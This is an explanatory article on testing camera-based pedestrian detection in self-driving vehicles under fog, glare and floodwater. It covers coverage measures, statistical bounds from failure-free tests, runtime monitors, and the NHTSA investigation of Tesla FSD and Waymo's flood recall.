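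Predictions also depend on the street, even when the detector is the same. Li and colleagues predicted passes and failures for new pictures from drives they had already tested, and got 77.8 per cent of the weather conditions right without running the detector on the new picture. Four tests on that picture raised this to 82.0 per cent, but the method still predicted a pass for 16 per cent of the conditions in which the detector failed. Li and colleagues leave open whether the predictions would hold in natural weather on a new route.

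The most useful evidence for the van would be a smaller version of the table of 1,000 situations, filled in with real test results. The testers could place dummy pedestrians at measured distances in a few closed streets, record them on a clear day, and return on foggy mornings with an instrument that measures visibility. They would then add simulated fog of the same visibility to the clear recordings and compare the detector's results on real and simulated fog case by case. Public datasets seldom allow this comparison. CATS-V2V, a collection that Li and colleagues mention, covers ten road locations with ten drives each in varying weather and light, but the traffic can change between drives. For rain, a chamber with a measured rain rate could supply some of the real recordings.

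The number of real failures limits what the testers can learn. If the simulator finds 30 of 50 real failures, its true detection rate probably lies between 46 and 72 per cent. If it finds 6 of 10, the range is 31 to 83 per cent, too wide to distinguish a poor simulator from a good one. The testers should therefore choose distances and fog near the point where the detector begins to fail, and keep some easier situations to catch failures that the simulator misses. When the company changes the detector, they can test it on the same recordings without waiting for more fog, but a new camera requires new recordings from the street.

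## Conditions and failures that the tests miss

Even if simulated fog correctly predicts, in the outdoor comparison, every pedestrian that the van's detector misses in real fog, the van can still fail in ways that no test revealed. Smoke from a burning warehouse may drift across the road, although the list of test conditions did not include smoke. Fog, low sun and a wet windscreen may occur together, although the pairwise plan never combined all three. Visibility may also fall to 30 metres, below the 50 metres of the thickest simulated fog. That drop cuts the contrast of a pedestrian 18 metres away from 34 to 17 per cent.

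Test results can also go out of date, because the supplier may update the detector, a garage may fit a windscreen with a different tint, or the town may replace its street lights. Tesla made a much larger change when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, according to NHTSA. Fog hardly affects radar, so evidence that the old combination worked in fog would be little reason to expect cameras alone to work there.

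### How a thousandth of the driving can carry most of the risk

The van's total failure probability is the sum of two parts, one for conditions on the testers' list and one for everything else:

$$P_{\text{fail}}=(1-u)\,p_{\text{listed}}+u\,p_{\text{unlisted}}.$$

Here *u* is the share of use that falls outside the list, and each *p* is the failure probability in one kind of condition, listed or unlisted. Suppose the list covers 99.9 per cent of the van's encounters with pedestrians, and the van fails in one in a million listed encounters and one in a hundred unlisted ones.

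| Conditions | Share of encounters | Failure probability | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |
| Unlisted | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 0.00001 |

The unlisted conditions contribute about ten times as much risk as all the listed ones combined. If the van meets 100,000 pedestrians a year, it will fail about 1.1 times a year, whereas the failure rate calculated from the test results alone is once in ten years.

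Making the detector ten times as reliable in listed conditions would reduce the total by only 8 per cent. Halving the unlisted share by adding conditions such as smoke to the list would reduce the total by 45 per cent, but only if the van also becomes as reliable in those conditions as in the ones already listed.

These figures are invented, and a real company would struggle to measure the two for unlisted conditions. It's reasonable to expect a higher failure rate under those conditions, because nobody has trained or corrected the detector for them, but some will be harmless, probably including rainbows.

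### What no failures in *n* tests can show

If a system fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent tests, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To get a 95 per cent upper bound, testers find the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

This gives the earlier figure of 3,000 runs for a bound of one in 1,000, and three million runs for a bound of one in a million. The 95 per cent means that if the true failure rate is above the bound, fewer than one series of tests in 20 will end without a failure. It is not the probability that this particular detector is good enough.

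Independence matters a great deal. If 3,000 video frames come from ten clips and each clip amounts to about one test, the bound is 26 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. (The shortcut 3/*n* gives 30 per cent, because it is accurate only for larger *n*.)

The bound also applies only to the distribution from which the testers drew their conditions. Three million simulated encounters from the list could support the one-in-a-million figure for listed conditions. The van's overall failure rate in the example would still be 11 times as high, and more encounters from the same list would never reveal it. For the same reason, the formula does not apply to a worst-case search that found no failures.

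Supervised driving on the van's real routes includes unlisted conditions automatically. At the overall rate in the example, about 270,000 real encounters would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure. That is less than three years of driving for one van, or about a month for a fleet of 33. But the result would apply only to those routes, that period's weather and that version of the software. After an update, the company can add new encounters to the old total only if it has good reason to think the failure rate is unchanged.

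### Three meanings of "covered"

A company that reports 100 per cent coverage may have counted items on a checklist, combinations of settings or hours of real use. The table compares these three measures for the van, using the earlier test plan's five factors with four levels each. The shares of real use are invented, and each encounter counts towards the nearest tested combination.

| Test plan | Adverse conditions on the checklist | Combinations of levels | Real encounters |
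|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, dry scene only | 0 of 5 | 0.1% | 80% |
| Clear scene, plus each condition alone at its worst | 5 of 5 | 0.6% | 81% |
| All 1,024 combinations | 5 of 5 | 100% | 99.9% |

A checklist is good for finding conditions that are missing entirely, as in Zendel and colleagues' trial on three datasets, but a tick doesn't record how severe a condition was. Counting combinations reveals more of the gaps, but only within the chosen ranges. Fog with 30 metres' visibility, for instance, would count towards the 50-metre level, so an untested severity can go unnoticed even in the last column.

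In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) use *k*-projection coverage, which measures how many combinations of *k* labelled factors the test data contain (pairwise coverage when *k* = 2). The software they use can also suggest the picture that would fill the most gaps, such as a sunny scene with snow and a rainbow. Sahu and Carlan advise filtering these suggestions by how likely the scene is and how hard it is to obtain. They then test the model on the new data and treat a lower score as a sign that the data expose weaknesses. Scores fell in both of their case studies, on stop signs and railway tracks. However, unrealistic pictures can also lower the score, so someone still has to look at the new pictures.

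Coverage of real use is the closest of the three to risk, but ordinary weather dominates it. The first plan in the table covers 80 per cent of encounters without testing any bad weather. To estimate the unlisted share of driving, the testers could pick moments at random from recorded drives and check each against the list. If 3,000 independent moments all fit, the 3/*n* rule puts the unlisted share below about 0.1 per cent. In the worked example, an unlisted share of that size caused most of the failures.

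### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) concerns glare, fog and airborne dust, which the agency calls relatively common in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The alleged defect is in the software that should detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002 in the preliminary evaluation.

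Published counts of the incidents differ, partly because they measure different things. NHTSA lists nine crashes, two reported by the manufacturer and seven drawn from mandatory crash reports or the media. The agency is also examining six incidents that may be related but are not on that list.

Sources disagree on the casualty figures. A Reuters story published by KSL, *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles*, gives one fatal crash and two injury crashes. Marquette (2026), in *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*, reports two injuries and one death, while Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports one injury and one death. NHTSA's form lists two "injury incidents" but only one injury, plus one fatal incident and one death. The fatal crash is probably also one of the two injury incidents. If so, one person was injured and another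 died, as Electrek reports.

The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that "data and labeling limitations" prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The count also depends on the definition of reduced visibility, which NHTSA limits in its letter to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. The agency notes that wipers and headlights may deal with ordinary rain and darkness.

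Dividing nine by 3.2 million does not give a failure rate, because the 3.2 million includes every equipped car, whether or not its owner uses the system. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven in each mode and for a list of cars with active subscriptions. Those figures would not show how many of the miles were driven in glare or fog.

Tesla says FSD needs an attentive driver who intervenes when necessary. According to NHTSA, Tesla also told investors in April 2025 that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the camera's degradation in glare. Tesla made a more modest claim about an update to the detection software, finding that it might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

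Tesla's public statements have been broader. NHTSA's letter quotes a Tesla post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by chief executive Elon Musk that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". The agency asks whether such statements match what the system can do. Taken literally, they describe an operational design domain (ODD) with no weather limit, which no finite set of tests could support.

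Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including the one for records of tests and simulations. The investigation appears to still be open as of early December 2026, with no recall over the visibility problem. According to Electrek, NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027. Marquette writes that if the agency finds a defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one.

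None of this shows what Tesla had tested before the crashes. NHTSA asked how far away the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust its training and test data contain. The public can't see all of Tesla's answers. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records one response with no public version, and Tesla asked the agency in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) to withhold marked data on eight incidents.

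Tesla may have tested only mild glare, or tested severe glare in a simulator that made it too mild. It may also have known the system's limits and relied on the driver. Each explanation would call for a different change to the tests, so outsiders should not cite the case as proof that Tesla omitted fog from its tests.

### Floodwater and the limits of scope

Test plans also leave some conditions out on purpose. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's framework, for example, excludes flooding from its vehicle-dynamics tests. This can be sensible, since a van that never enters floodwater doesn't need to steer well in it. But someone then has to make sure the van recognises floodwater and stays out, and two teams can easily each assume that the other is doing so.

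On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, approached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted. The flood swept the car away, The Washington Times (2026) reported, and nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 automated driving systems.

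The Japanese exclusion did not cause this accident, and nothing indicates that Waymo used the framework. The exclusion and the accident also concern different parts of driving. A vehicle-dynamics test would measure how the car handles on a flooded surface, but a car could do well in it and still wrongly decide to enter deep water. To find Waymo's fault, testers would need a closed-loop test in which the correct response to deep water is to stop.

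Waymo had evidently considered floods, since one of its simulated scenes, from two months before the accident, shows a flooded cul-de-sac. The recall concerns higher-speed roads, where the system "may slow but not stop". Waymo hasn't published which combinations of flooding and speed it had tested, so it's unclear whether it had tested this one. Either way, a simulated flood scene is weak evidence that the car will handle a real flood.

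Waymo's software detected the hazard but took the wrong action, whereas the software in the Tesla investigation failed to detect its own poor visibility or warned too late. Better cameras would probably not have helped the Waymo car, and a rule to stop at deep water would not help a Tesla when sun glare obscures its view.

### Adding failures from the road to the list

Field reports are the most direct way to find conditions that the testers missed, including those that don't involve weather. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 after some entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The van's testers could add both situations to their plan without waiting for the van to fail.

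How much each failure report helps depends on how the risk from unlisted conditions is spread among them. If ten equally risky conditions account for all of it, fixing one removes a tenth of the risk. If there are 1,000, fixing one removes a thousandth, and a single van that fails in unlisted conditions once a year would need centuries to encounter most of them. A large fleet would encounter them sooner, but it would also have more accidents in the meantime.

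The company can learn without waiting for crashes by recording unusual encounters that end well. In the worked example, the van meets 100 pedestrians a year in unlisted conditions and fails with one of them, so a log of everything unusual could contain 100 useful cases instead of the one in a crash log. The company would need software or people to recognise the unusual cases, and consistent labels so that engineers can find them again. Tesla struggled to count one kind of crash because of labelling problems, despite its enormous fleet.

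How quickly a company responds to a failure also matters. Tesla took seven months to report a fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA, and began developing an update to its detection software the day after the report. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the San Antonio accident and decided on a recall four days later. It had the advantage of owning all its cars and being able to change where they drive. But another empty Waymo car had got stuck in floodwater earlier that month, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026), and whatever Waymo did about it did not prevent the second incident.

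### Noticing trouble while driving

No test set can contain every possible input, so Sahu and Carlan recommend a runtime monitor, software that checks during operation whether the input resembles anything the model has been tested on. If it doesn't, the system restricts or ignores the model's output. They suggest using the failures that the monitor misses to measure the remaining risk.

In the worked example, a monitor that catches 90 per cent of unlisted encounters and always stops the van safely would cut the total from 1.1 failures a year to about 0.2. That assumes the monitor is as likely to catch an encounter that would end in failure as one that wouldn't. If half of the failures occur in the 10 per cent of encounters that it misses, the total drops only to 0.6. This is plausible because the detector and the monitor may both treat the same unusual scene as normal.

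False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. A monitor that wrongly stops the van in 1 per cent of encounters would do so about 1,000 times a year, or nearly three times a day. NHTSA asked Tesla for details of any changes that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and of how those changes affected missed detections.

A warning to a human driver also has to come early. If the driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking, a van at 40 km/h travels 56 metres in that time and another 12 while braking. A monitor that is triggered only after the detector has missed somebody 18 metres away warns the driver too late. It has to react to the loss of contrast itself, long before a person is in danger. The form of the warning matters too. NHTSA wants to know why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime.

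A check for degraded sensors covers only some of the unlisted conditions. It may detect fog on the lens but can miss floodwater, because the picture may still be sharp. The San Antonio accident also shows that detecting the problem isn't enough without a suitable response.

### Driving less, or somewhere else

Restricting operation can reduce risk before engineers have fixed or fully understood a failure. Waymo's interim remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off higher-speed roads when and where flooding was more likely. The company said it was also refining its operations during intense rain (Transport Topics, 2026). When Waymo filed the recall report in May, it was still developing the final remedy.

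Suppose half of the van's unlisted encounters happen in the worst 1 per cent of hours, mostly during storms. Parking the van during those hours would prevent about 0.5 of its 1.1 expected failures a year and reduce its working time by 1 per cent. The testers wouldn't need to know whether hail, flying branches or floodwater would have caused the failures.

The restriction works only if the company can tell in time that bad weather is coming. A regional forecast may miss a fog bank by the river, and a van already on its round needs somewhere safe to stop. The company should therefore stop driving well before conditions reach the limit that the tests support. If tests support driving down to 100 metres' visibility, it could call the vans back at 200 metres, so they have time to get off the road if the fog thickens.

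Restrictions are harder to impose on a driver-assistance system in a privately owned car, because the owner chooses when and where to drive. The manufacturer can program the system not to start in poor visibility, or to hand control back to the driver, but either works only if the software detects those conditions. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla which conditions make FSD hand over to the driver, how long the handover takes, and which conditions the system cannot detect.
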